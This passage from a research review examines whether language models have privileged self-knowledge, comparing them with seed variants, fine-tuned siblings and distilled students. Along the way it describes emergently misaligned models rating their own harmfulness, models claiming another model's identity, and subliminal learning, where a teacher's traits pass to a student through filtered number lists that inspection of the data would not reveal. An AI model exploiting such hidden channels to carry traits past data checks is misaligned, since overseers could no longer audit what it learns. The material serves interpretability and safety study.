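Siblings that share the first tenth of their training lose about 31% of the disagreement, those that share half lose 63%, and those that share nine-tenths lose 82%. For both OLMo groups, the formula gives about 85%. The true loss is probably greater, because the formula gives only 86% for two models that never separate, which must lose 100%. The estimate is also a long extrapolation, because the experimental models had at most 170 million parameters and separated no later than 62.5% of the way through training. Unlike those models, the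 OLMo runs also switched to a different mixture of text when they separated.

So the OLMo variants were nearly second copies of one another. They are an excellent control for shared training, but they leave very little for the target to know that its sibling doesn't. To see how little, imagine a model whose prompted preferences depend only on its own direct preferences, plus noise that has nothing to do with any other model. Let *r* be the correlation between its prompted and direct preferences, and *s* the correlation between its direct preferences and a sibling's. Its prompted preferences will then correlate with the sibling's direct preferences at *r* × *s*, which gives it an advantage of

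*r* − *r* × *s* = *r* × (1 − *s*)

On the Wikipedia items, *r* was about 0.36 for the OLMo models. If *s* were 0.99, a model that relied entirely on its own probabilities would have an advantage of 0.004. The paper found that a model's direct preferences were not significantly less similar to its seed variants' preferences than to its own, so *s* could realistically be close to 1.

The OLMo comparison is somewhat more informative than this suggests, because it also pairs the 7-billion-parameter models with the 13-billion-parameter ones. AI2 trained the two sizes separately. With four models of each size, 32 of the 56 pairings between different models combine the two sizes. If the similarity between the sizes were 0.9, a model that relied entirely on its own probabilities should have an average advantage of about 0.02 on the Wikipedia items.

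The observed advantage was 0.007. All the *p*-values in this comparison are above 0.25, which implies a margin of error of at least 0.012 on that figure. The experiment therefore can't rule out an advantage of almost 0.02, which is about what we would see in this example if the model relied completely on its own probabilities.

### What adjusting for similarity removes

To use all 21 models, Song, Hu and Mahowald fitted a regression, an equation that estimates the influence of several factors at once:

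correlation of A's answers with B's probabilities = constant + *b* × similarity of A and B + adjustment for the type of pair

They measured similarity as the correlation between the two models' direct preferences. The baseline was a model paired with itself, with an adjustment of zero. They reasoned that if models had privileged access, a model would match its own probabilities better than similarity alone predicts. This same-model effect would give all the other types of pair negative adjustments.

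None of the adjustments was significantly negative. On the 294 grammar items, *b* was 0.10, and the adjustment for seed variants was +0.004, indistinguishable from zero. Pairs from the same family and pairs from different families each had a significant adjustment of about +0.05. The four sets of word-prediction items showed the same pattern, with adjustments of +0.05 to +0.09 for these two types. Models therefore matched themselves less well than the regression predicted from their similarity to themselves.

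This method avoids counting similarity between models as introspection. A model is always more like itself than like any other model, so it can match its own behaviour best without consulting its own states. But the adjustment can also discount real access to those states, as a simplified example shows.

Each model's direct preferences include some that it shares with other models, such as a preference for grammatical sentences, and some that are its own. Suppose the correlation between the target's answers and another model's probabilities is 0.3 times the similarity between the two models. For a sibling with a similarity of 0.8, the correlation would be 0.24. A model's similarity to itself is 1, so the same rule predicts a correlation of 0.30 between the target's answers and its own probabilities. The regression shows a same-model effect only if the actual correlation is higher than 0.30.

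| What the target's answers reflect | Correlation with the sibling's probabilities | Correlation with its own probabilities | Same-model effect in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared preferences only | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Shared preferences, and quirks half as strongly | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Shared preferences and quirks equally | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Quirks twice as strongly as shared preferences | 0.24 | 0.36 | +0.06 |

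When the answers reflect shared preferences and quirks equally, the target draws on everything in its own probabilities and has a real advantage of 0.06 over its sibling, but the regression attributes all of that advantage to similarity. If quirks count half as much as shared preferences, the target still has an advantage of 0.03, but the regression estimates a negative effect. The effect is positive only when a model's answers reflect its quirks *more* strongly than the preferences it shares with other models, which is a much harder test than whether it has any access to its quirks.

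The problem arises because a model's similarity to itself is 1 by construction. The researchers compare a set of numbers with itself, so everything matches, including anything in the direct measure that has little to do with grammar, such as the model's reaction to an unusual word. Between two models, these things act like measurement error and make the models look less alike than they are. The regression estimates *b* entirely from pairs of different models, because all the pairs of a model with itself have the same similarity. It then extends the line to 1, a similarity that only a model paired with itself can have.

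The negative same-model effects suggest that the models' answers mostly reflected shared knowledge. This fits the researchers' conclusion that prompted answers and sentence probabilities draw on different information. The effects don't rule out some influence from the models' own quirks.

A researcher could reduce the problem by measuring each model's similarity to itself with two different sets of sentences that test the same rules of grammar. The result would be below 1, so the regression would no longer predict that the model's answers reflect accidents of particular sentences. Reporting the simple difference between the target and a moderately similar sibling would also help, because that difference includes any effect of access to quirks.

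### Questions about English, put to untrained models

Most of the prompts didn't ask the model about itself. Of the eight grammar prompts, five asked whether a sentence was good, grammatical or acceptable English, and three asked what the model would be likely to produce. In the word-prediction experiment, two of the six prompts asked about the model. The main results average over all the prompts.

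This matters most on the items where models disagree. A model might give a higher probability to "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk", perhaps because "cabinet is" is a common sequence, and still correctly answer that "are" is better English. Its answer would then not match its own probabilities. This mismatch is the finding for a linguist who wants to know whether prompting reveals the same knowledge as probabilities, but somebody testing self-reports would find separate results for the three prompts about the model useful.

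Song, Hu and Mahowald also deliberately used models with no training in reporting on themselves, because they wanted to know whether introspection emerges without it. But in Binder and colleagues' experiment, models predicted their own replies much more accurately after such training. The newer study therefore could not detect an ability that appears only after training. Its OLMo models had only been pretrained, with no instruction training, so the seed variants had the least practice at answering questions of any kind.

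Larger models might be better at introspection, so the researchers repeated the regression using only models with at least 70 billion parameters. They again found no evidence of it. But this group had no seed variants, so its most closely related models were pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

The low correlations depend less on the choice of siblings than the study's other results do. On the 294 grammar items, no model's answers correlated with its own probabilities above 0.25, so those probabilities accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in its answers. Models that routinely used their own probabilities to answer should have shown much higher correlations, whatever their siblings did. So it is reasonable to conclude that untrained models of this generation made little use of their own sentence probabilities when answering questions about English. The study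 provides much less evidence about whether a trained model can predict its own short replies.

### Self-modelling without introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey considers this study alongside that of Binder and colleagues and reaches a different conclusion from Song, Hu and Mahowald. He concludes that models do model themselves better than other models can, because each has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, the concepts and distinctions it formed in training and uses to process text. But he doesn't think either study shows introspection, which in his view requires a model to have some awareness of its own processing.

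On this reading, Llama can predict which animal it would name because it uses the same abstractions for predicting and naming. It doesn't need to observe itself doing either. Lindsey would call this self-modelling or self-simulation and reserve "introspection" for access to a model's current internal states. He tested for such access by altering those states directly. Singh and colleagues make a similar distinction.

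Lindsey also cites a model that had one mechanism for recognising whether it knew about a person or thing and another for retrieving the facts. The recognition mechanism can help the model say correctly that it doesn't know someone, without inspecting the retrieval process. An accurate statement about the limits of a model's knowledge may therefore come from a specialised circuit that training built for that purpose.

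Song, Hu and Mahowald treat a model's similarity to itself as something to subtract before looking for privileged access, whereas Lindsey treats a model's possession of its own abstractions as the privileged access. Under both interpretations, a model's advantage should shrink as its siblings become more similar to it, so the pattern across related models can't show which is right. They differ over whether the part of the advantage that similarity explains counts as privileged access.

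A better test with seed variants would combine the two earlier experiments. Researchers could fine-tune each of two models trained separately from the start, such as a pair of the larger Delphi models, to predict both its own short replies and the other's. The result would show how much of the gap that Binder and colleagues found between unrelated models comes from family resemblance. Even if each model predicted its own replies much better, the cause could still be self-modelling under Lindsey's interpretation, because two models that start from different random weights may learn somewhat different abstractions from the same text.

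## Fine-tuned siblings and earlier checkpoints as the control

Unlike seed variants, which are trained separately from the start, fine-tuned siblings share most of their abstractions, and a small research group can afford to make them. The model they were fine-tuned from is usually still available as an earlier checkpoint, so it can serve as another control.

### Two branches from one ancestor

Suppose a model gives in to half of the users who dispute its answers. A researcher trains one copy until it gives in 80% of the time and another until it gives in 20% of the time, then asks each copy how often it gives in. The answers depend on whether the copies draw on self-knowledge or on the training they share.

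| Source of the self-report | Copy that gives in 80% of the time | Copy that gives in 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A description inherited from the ancestor | "50%" | "50%" |
| A description learned along with the new habit | "80%" | "20%" |
| The copy's own states | "80%" | "20%" |

Answers that move apart in the right directions therefore rule out an inherited description, but not one that came with the new training.

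### Traits taught only by example

One precaution is to train each copy only on examples of the habit, never on descriptions of it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned some models only on examples of risky choices and others only on examples of cautious ones, and the models could then describe their preference. Other models learned to write insecure code, or to play Make Me Say, a game the model wins by getting the user to say a secret word that the model never says itself.

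Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments with a much smaller change. They kept the original weights fixed and added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that could push one layer's activations in only one direction. The tuned models described themselves correctly in all their answers about risk, 85% of those about code, and 56% or 66% of those about the secret word, depending on the word. Adding one fixed vector to the activations worked about as well. The descriptions were also specific to the trait. A vector trained on risky choices made a model describe its code as insecure in only about 20% of answers, and a vector trained on insecure code made a model call itself risk-seeking in about 10%.

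Jack Lindsey argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the risk experiments require privileged access, and that the success of a single vector points to an introspective mechanism. But the explanation could be simpler, because a vector that makes a model favour risk when it chooses a gamble might also make it favour the word "risk" when someone asks "risk or safety?", whoever the question is about. A researcher could check this by asking the tuned model what a typical investor would prefer, or what its ancestor would. If it answers "risk" there too, its self-report isn't specifically about itself.

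Self-ratings of harmfulness raise the same difficulty. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that went through two rounds of fine-tuning. The first made them broadly harmful, a side effect called emergent misalignment, and the second reversed it. The models rated themselves more harmful after the first round than before it or after the second. An inherited self-description would have stayed the same throughout. But a model that has learned to write harmful text may call itself harmful for the same reason it writes other harmful things.

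### Preferences that common sense can't supply

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models much more detailed traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five respects, including floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The correct choice was the option with the higher weighted total.

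The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the attribute weights behind those choices. They then estimated the weights behind each tuned model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They asked the earlier checkpoints, which had not had this training, the same questions. In a second experiment, they trained the tuned models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half.

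| Correlation of reported weights with the weights behind the tuned model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor's report | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Tuned model's report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Tuned model's report after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The ancestors' near-zero correlations show that common sense and older training data don't explain the tuned models' accuracy. But the ancestors had never seen the characters' choices, so they can't show how much a model could infer from those choices without access to its own states.

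Training the models to report their preferences also helped them report preferences that the researchers had not implanted. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense could help here too, because different models may have similar ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would prefer. Without a sibling's answers to the same questions, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from self-knowledge.

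### Does the description come with the trait?

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices may also have disposed the models to report the right weights without introspecting. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of real-time monitoring. A model that has learned Macbeth dislikes high ceilings could use this fact both to choose for Macbeth and to describe his taste, as it would any other fact about a character.

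*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) compares two checkpoints of Qwen3-32B from the same kind of training. At the earlier checkpoint, the model's choices correlated 0.82 with the preferences in the training data, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. At the later one, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model therefore learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices, so acquiring a trait doesn't automatically bring the ability to describe it. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose well but never to report accurately.

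By the later checkpoint, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can put a preference into words only if the information is available early enough for its existing language machinery to use. An experiment with the smaller Qwen3-14B supports this. The model could not report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

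The researchers then trained small adapters, each for a single character, on top of both checkpoints. They measured how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and to its reports, and compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 matched models that did not. This suggests that the model uses the same stored information to choose and to report, rather than storing a description separately from the preference, although 0.34 is well below 1.

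*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also compared checkpoints of models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The reports mostly described the general behaviour the models had acquired instead of echoing the training data, and they depended on the model's state at each checkpoint, not on its training dataset.

### An advantage that runs in the family

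In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked one sibling to describe another, which none of these experiments did. They used features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are directions in the model's activations that respond to a particular kind of text, such as the names of cities. The researchers inserted each feature into the input of an "explainer" model as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to say what the feature responds to. They then tested it on 1,550 new features, and another language model scored how closely its descriptions matched existing ones.

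They also asked the explainers to describe whole activations, which training had not covered. The score here is 100 times the correlation between the real activity across a text and the activity that the description predicts.

| Explainer | Relation to the target | Similarity of activations | Score on features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | The target, after explainer training | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
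| Llama-3-8B | Previous version | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The target, after instruction training | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with help in translating activations | Larger model from the same family | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unrelated | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3-8B is probably the target's ancestor, or close to it, because two networks that had started from different random weights would hardly have such similar activations. It described the target's features as well as the target did, and so did the Instruct version. The gap between the target and Qwen therefore divides as follows:

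76.2 − 70.3 = (76.2 − 77.0) + (77.0 − 70.3)

5.9 = −0.8 + 6.7

The −0.8 is within the margin of error, so the whole advantage over Qwen comes from the Llama lineage rather than from being the target itself. On whole activations the gap is much larger, at 28.6 points, but Llama-3-8B closes 28.2 of them. The Instruct version did slightly worse there than the target, by 2.8 points.

The need to translate another model's activations probably explains most of this pattern. Llama-3.1-70B has an extra layer for this purpose. The model scored 12.6 on whole activations when that layer started from random values, and 33.8 when the layer was first trained to align the two models' activations.

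*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says that an explainer built from the target's own weights usually works better than one built from another model. It treats this as evidence that the target already encodes much of what it needs to interpret itself, but concludes that privileged access is possible only on some tasks. The relatives' scores suggest that a sibling encodes nearly as much of what is needed to interpret the target.

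Differences in ability can complicate the comparison, as an experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B shows. The model scored 43.5 when it described its own features, its Instruct version scored 57.1 on the same features, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Instruction training evidently made Gemma much better at describing features. To separate this skill from self-knowledge, the researchers would also need to have both Gemma models describe the Instruct version's features.

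Li and colleagues ran two further tests, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B made predictions about themselves and each other. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another run, for example from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of", and the explainer predicts how the output will change. In input ablation, the explainer predicts how an answer to a multiple-choice question would change if the researchers removed a hint such as "The answer is B". The scores are the percentages of predictions that were exactly correct.

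| Test | Qwen on Qwen | Llama on Qwen | Qwen on Llama | Llama on Llama | Crossed self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 64.0 | 54.1 | 41.7 | 48.6 | 16.8 |
| Input ablation | 83.4 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 63.8 | 32.4 |

These effects are large, averaging 8.4 and 16.2 points per model, and a difference in general ability can't produce them. But the only control was an unrelated model. A related model such as Llama-3-8B might have predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers just as well as it described that model's features.

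As with the two hungry twins, a tie between such similar models is weak evidence against individual self-knowledge. A better test would focus on cases where the two models differ.

### When a model and its ancestor disagree

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, designed such a test, in which the ancestor's behaviour supplies the wrong answer. They used the hint questions again, mostly with Qwen3-8B, and proceeded in four steps:

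1. They recorded the ancestor's answers to each question with and without the hint, and turned them into explanations. If it answered A with the hint and B without it, the explanation was that removing the hint would change the answer to B.
2. They trained a copy of the ancestor to produce these explanations, with a penalty for changing how it answered ordinary questions.
3. They recorded the trained model's own answers, some of which had changed despite the penalty. It might now answer B with or without the hint, so the correct explanation would be that the answer would stay the same.
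4. They asked the trained model for explanations on new questions and compared these with both models' behaviour.

A model that had only memorised its training material would describe the ancestor's behaviour. The researchers never told the trained model how its behaviour had changed, so it had no description of the change to memorise.

Its explanations matched its own behaviour about 88% of the time and the ancestor's 78.5% of the time. Questions on which the two models behave alike add equally to both scores, so the gap comes entirely from the conflicts:

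gap = share of questions in conflict × (share of conflicts matching self − share matching ancestor)

The trained model's explanations matched its own behaviour in 79% of conflicts. If its explanations in the other 21% all matched the ancestor's behaviour, conflicts on about one question in six would produce the observed gap.

The researchers repeated the test on two other tasks. In one, the model judged whether a Reddit poster had behaved badly, then had to say how its verdict would change without an instruction that framed the post. In the other, it had to say whether it would still refuse or comply with a request if the prompt did not mention the user's role, such as sex-education teacher. The trained models' explanations matched their own behaviour in 82% of conflicts on the Reddit task and 63% on the refusal task.

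The refusal result is the weakest of the three because some of the conflicts may have been noise. A language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, and the free-text replies can vary between attempts. The hint result also held for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b, and a smaller and a larger Qwen model.

### What the penalty does

Without the penalty in the second step, the result reversed, and the trained model's explanations matched the ancestor's behaviour better than its own. The full training objective was to minimise

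error on the ancestor's explanations + λ × change from the ancestor's behaviour

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main experiments used a λ of 1, but 0.005 was enough for the explanations to follow the model's own behaviour. During training, the model kept both of the ancestor's answers, with and without the hint, on about 86% of questions with the penalty and only 54% without it.

Holding a model close to its ancestor would make it describe itself, plausibly because most of the training explanations also fit the model's current behaviour, so the easiest way to produce them is to reuse the computation that answers the questions. If the model's behaviour has drifted far from the ancestor's, reusing that computation produces too many wrong explanations, and the model has to learn the ancestor's behaviour separately.

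Guo and colleagues tested this by rewriting the training explanations at every step, so that a chosen share fitted the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. The model's explanations followed its own behaviour when at least 70% of the training explanations fitted it, and became inaccurate about both models when 60% or fewer did. The model's resemblance to its ancestor hardly varied across these runs, so it was not the deciding factor.

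The training explanations didn't even have to describe the ancestor. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some or all of Qwen's explanations with ones that described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the penalty still kept Qwen's behaviour close to what it had been. The correct explanations for the two models agreed on only 53% of questions. When every training explanation described Llama, Qwen's explanations still fitted Qwen better than Llama, although their accuracy about Qwen fell from 88% to 69%. Qwen's behaviour did not become more like Llama's, even though a student model can pick up traits from a teacher's outputs.

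This result is hard to reconcile with the 70% threshold, since Llama's explanations would have matched Qwen's behaviour only a little over half the time. The threshold experiment used random errors and a higher learning rate (larger adjustments to the weights at each step), so its exact figure probably doesn't apply to other training set-ups. Other results also complicate the account. Higher learning rates made the model drift further from its ancestor, yet widened its advantage in describing itself. Small adapters changed behaviour less than full fine-tuning did, but produced no advantage. Guo and colleagues say their explanation of when the effect appears is incomplete.

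The reversed result shows a practical risk in training models to report on themselves. A self-report can be accurate when the developer writes the training data but out of date by the time training ends. The fine-tuning experiments in *Strangers to Themselves* had the same problem. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the tuned model was partly describing its behaviour from before the training.

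### Behaviour that no explanation covered

The changes in behaviour in the main experiment were accidental. Guo and colleagues also introduced changes deliberately, using "Jabberwocky" questions about imaginary science. One asked which label the "Lomar schema" gives to a "sorvian crystal specimen" and offered four nonsense words as options. The model learned to answer these questions while it learned to explain its answers to ordinary ones, but its training included no explanations for the Jabberwocky questions.

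It nevertheless explained its answers to them correctly 90.5% of the time. A sibling that had received the explanation training but had never seen the made-up questions explained this model's behaviour no better than chance. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the sibling did not know the invented answers. A model that has learned "Tilmare-zi" as the right label may need only that fact to predict what it would say without a hint.

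A second set of made-up questions avoids this weakness, because the model had seen neither the questions nor any answers to them. When given a hint, the model followed it, so to explain itself correctly it had to name the option it would have picked without the hint. These picks were arbitrary and spread almost evenly over the four options, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The model's explanations were correct 79.8% of the time. This resembles the changed-behaviour experiment of Binder and colleagues, but here no training example could have supplied the answer directly. A sibling trained on the same made-up material might still have picked the same options, and the researchers did not test one.

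They came closer to the two-branch design when they mixed explanation training with more realistic material, such as real conversations with users, unusually warm replies that make a model more agreeable, and blunt refusals of harmful requests. All of this material changed the models' behaviour on the original tasks. In each of four such combinations, the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than they fitted the ancestor's behaviour. The model also explained its new behaviour better than a sibling did that had the same explanation training without the extra material.

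### An informed sibling

The trained model might also have done well on its own behaviour because that behaviour had become easier for anyone to explain. For example, if it had stopped following hints altogether, the explanation "the answer would stay the same" would always be right. But the model was accurate both when its answer would change and when it would not, which rules out this extreme case.

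To rule out less obvious simplifications in the first trained model's behaviour, Guo and colleagues trained a second-generation explainer. They started again from the ancestor's weights and trained a new copy on the first model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the first model correctly 78.5% of the time, the same rate at which the first model had explained the ancestor. The first model's behaviour was therefore no easier to learn than the ancestor's.

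The second explainer started from the same weights as the first, so it is also a fine-tuned sibling trained on the target's record. The target scored 88%, about 9.5 points higher than this sibling. Neither general text about chatbots nor shared weights can easily explain that gap, and the sibling had thousands of examples to learn from. The result is much stronger evidence for individual self-knowledge than the target's advantage over Qwen in the feature experiment, where related models did just as well.

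However, the sibling may not have been a fair control. Its explanations fitted its own behaviour better than the target model's behaviour, so it was partly describing itself. The questions it received asked how "the assistant" would answer, without saying that the assistant was a different model. A better control would name the target in every question and reward the sibling for distinguishing the two models. If the sibling then reached 88%, the target's advantage would have come from the sibling's habit of describing itself.

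### Reusing the answer or observing it

Activation patching gives some idea of how the trained model produces its explanations. Guo and colleagues paired questions that had the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of them. They copied activations from one question to the other, one position at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the model's answer and its explanation. If the model uses the same internal information for both, the positions that strongly affect one should strongly affect the other.

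The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the ancestor. The comparison between the two trained models is the most informative, because the ancestor could hardly produce correct explanations. This comparison suggests that the penalty led the model to base its explanations on the computation behind its answers. The evidence was less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint, because copying activations shifted the answer and the explanation together in only one of the two directions.

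A model can reuse a computation in this way without observing it. Suppose a model says Jupiter has the most moons, and further training changes its answer to Saturn. If asked what it would say without a hint, the model can reply "Saturn" just by thinking about planets. Its explanation would then change along with its behaviour, because the same new belief produces both. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical account of self-knowledge that works like this, in which people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true.

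The model can't work out from facts about planets whether a hint would sway it, though, and the trained model was good at predicting this too. It might predict this by working out its answer twice, once with the hint and once without, or by using some internal sign of how unsure it is. Either method would give it privileged access relative to a sibling with different answers. Singh and colleagues would still want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that their models have this kind of awareness. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue, so they don't know whether a model that has learned to explain the effect of hints could also explain why it refuses a request.

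## Distillation pairs as the control

Fine-tuned siblings are alike because they share weights, whereas a distillation pair is alike because the student learned to reproduce the teacher's text. If that text included descriptions of the teacher, the student may have learned to repeat them as descriptions of itself.

### Whose behaviour does the report fit?

Suppose a teacher gives in to 80% of users who dispute its answers, and often remarks that it gives in too easily. A student trains on its conversations. The remark is short and easy to learn, but the habit depends on the details of each dispute, so the student learns the remark fully and the habit only in part. If the student gives in 40% of the time, the remark describes the teacher more accurately than it describes the student.

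Disagreement items can detect this. The researcher asks the student 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether it would drop a particular answer if a user disputed it, and test conversations show that the two models behave differently on 200 of them. Each of the student's predictions about itself on those 200 matches only one model's behavior. If 150 match the student's behavior, the student has some information about itself that it did not get by copying the teacher's descriptions. If 150 match the teacher's behavior, the student probably inherited those descriptions.

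The second result could also arise because the teacher behaves like a typical chatbot and the student describes one. To check this, the researcher can ask an unrelated model what a typical chatbot would do on the same 200 questions. If its answers match the teacher's behavior on 140 of them, the student's 150 matches are little evidence of inheritance.

When the teacher is the target, the student is a demanding control, because it may have been trained on more of the teacher's remarks about itself than any other sibling was. But the student won't necessarily rely on those remarks. The Qwen model that Guo and colleagues trained on explanations of Llama still described itself better than it described Llama.

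### Models that give another model's name

The simplest disagreement item is the model's name, which many models sometimes get wrong. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* surveyed 190 models and found that about 60% gave a name other than their official one at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. *Some models don't identify with their official name* counted only answers that named a different language model, and found them in 36 of 102 models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude when a user said "hi".

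*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that its successor, Kimi K3, called itself Kimi in six of ten runs and Claude in the other four. The post also cites a controlled study by Greenblatt, in which reference models from the Qwen and GPT families never claimed to be Claude in 48 samples each. Greenblatt also found that most of the false claims came from a single phrasing of the question, so a rate such as four in ten depends as much on the wording of the question as on the model.

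When a model gives another model's name as its own, text about or by that other model has influenced the answer, but this doesn't show that anyone deliberately distilled it. Asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. Ordinary web text, which is full of conversations with well-known chatbots, is a more likely source of these answers than distillation.

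A correct name doesn't prove independence either, because a developer can teach a model its name with a few examples. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used questions about identity to look for signs of distillation. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none. But pretrained models gave more suspicious answers than their fine-tuned versions, which suggests that fine-tuning can hide a borrowed identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials.

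These cases show that a model can repeat as its own a statement that is true only of another model. They aren't failures of introspection, because a model doesn't need to observe itself to know its name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), an early study of such mistakes, also lists cases in which a model claimed another model's abilities. These claims are closer to the self-reports researchers would want to test, and they are harder to notice than a wrong name.

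### Traits that pass through numbers

A researcher might try to solve the problem by deleting everything the teacher says about itself before the student sees the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues found a reason to doubt that this is enough. They published their work first in 2025 and then in *Nature* in 2026, and named the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

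1. Tell the teacher, in its instructions, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. Delete every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining replies, without the instructions about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. A control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher chose them in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher chose them in 91.1%.

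The final question in that procedure is about the model itself, so the student acquired a self-report from data that contained no words. Its answers would match the teacher's, and a researcher who checked every line of the training data would see no way for it to have copied them.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect mostly to a single vector. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. Undoing the shift along that direction in trained students removed more than half of the acquired preference.

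### Why common starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why, and its core result is about a single small step of training.

1. The teacher and student start with the same weights.
2. The teacher learns a trait by changing its weights by a small step *d*, in the direction that most quickly reduces its error on the trait.
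3. The step also changes the teacher's output on an unrelated prompt, by approximately *Jd*. Here *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight.
4. The student, still at the starting weights, trains to match the teacher's new output on that prompt. Its own step is a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*, because *J*ᵀ converts the gap in outputs back into changes of the weights.
5. The overlap between the two steps is *d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|², which is a square and so can't be negative.

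The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the trait had no effect on the unrelated output. That direction reduces error on the trait, so the student also gets a little closer to the trait.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. Its liking for cats is *a*, and the number it writes is *a* + *b*. Both weights start at 1, so it writes 2. Training on cats raises the teacher's *a* to 2, and the teacher now writes 3. A student that starts from the same original weights is then trained to write 3 instead of 2. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each by 0.5, and the student's liking for cats rises from 1 to 1.5. A different student, which starts with *a* at 3 and *b* at 1, writes 4. Training it to write 3 lowers each weight by 0.5, so its liking for cats falls from 3 to 2.5. The difference between its number and the teacher's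 came mostly from its different starting weights, not from the teacher's training.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the first step near the common starting point, whereas real distillation takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many steps with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three meaningless spare ones. The teacher trained on real digits, and the student, from the same starting weights, trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average, where guessing would give about 10%. About 78% of the student's steps pointed slightly in the trait's direction. When they removed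 that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well.

In a similar experiment by Li, Ying and colleagues, students reached 75% with the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% with different ones.

### What gets through when the starts differ

Language models from different families showed the same failure. Cloud and colleagues reported no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same trait, but steering helped when both models were OLMo 3 siblings, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason. In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* still argued that transfer requires the same starting weights.

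Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found otherwise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They ran thousands of distillations with small models, varied what the teacher and student had in common, and counted the runs in which the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Family | What teacher and student had in common | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in points |
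|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
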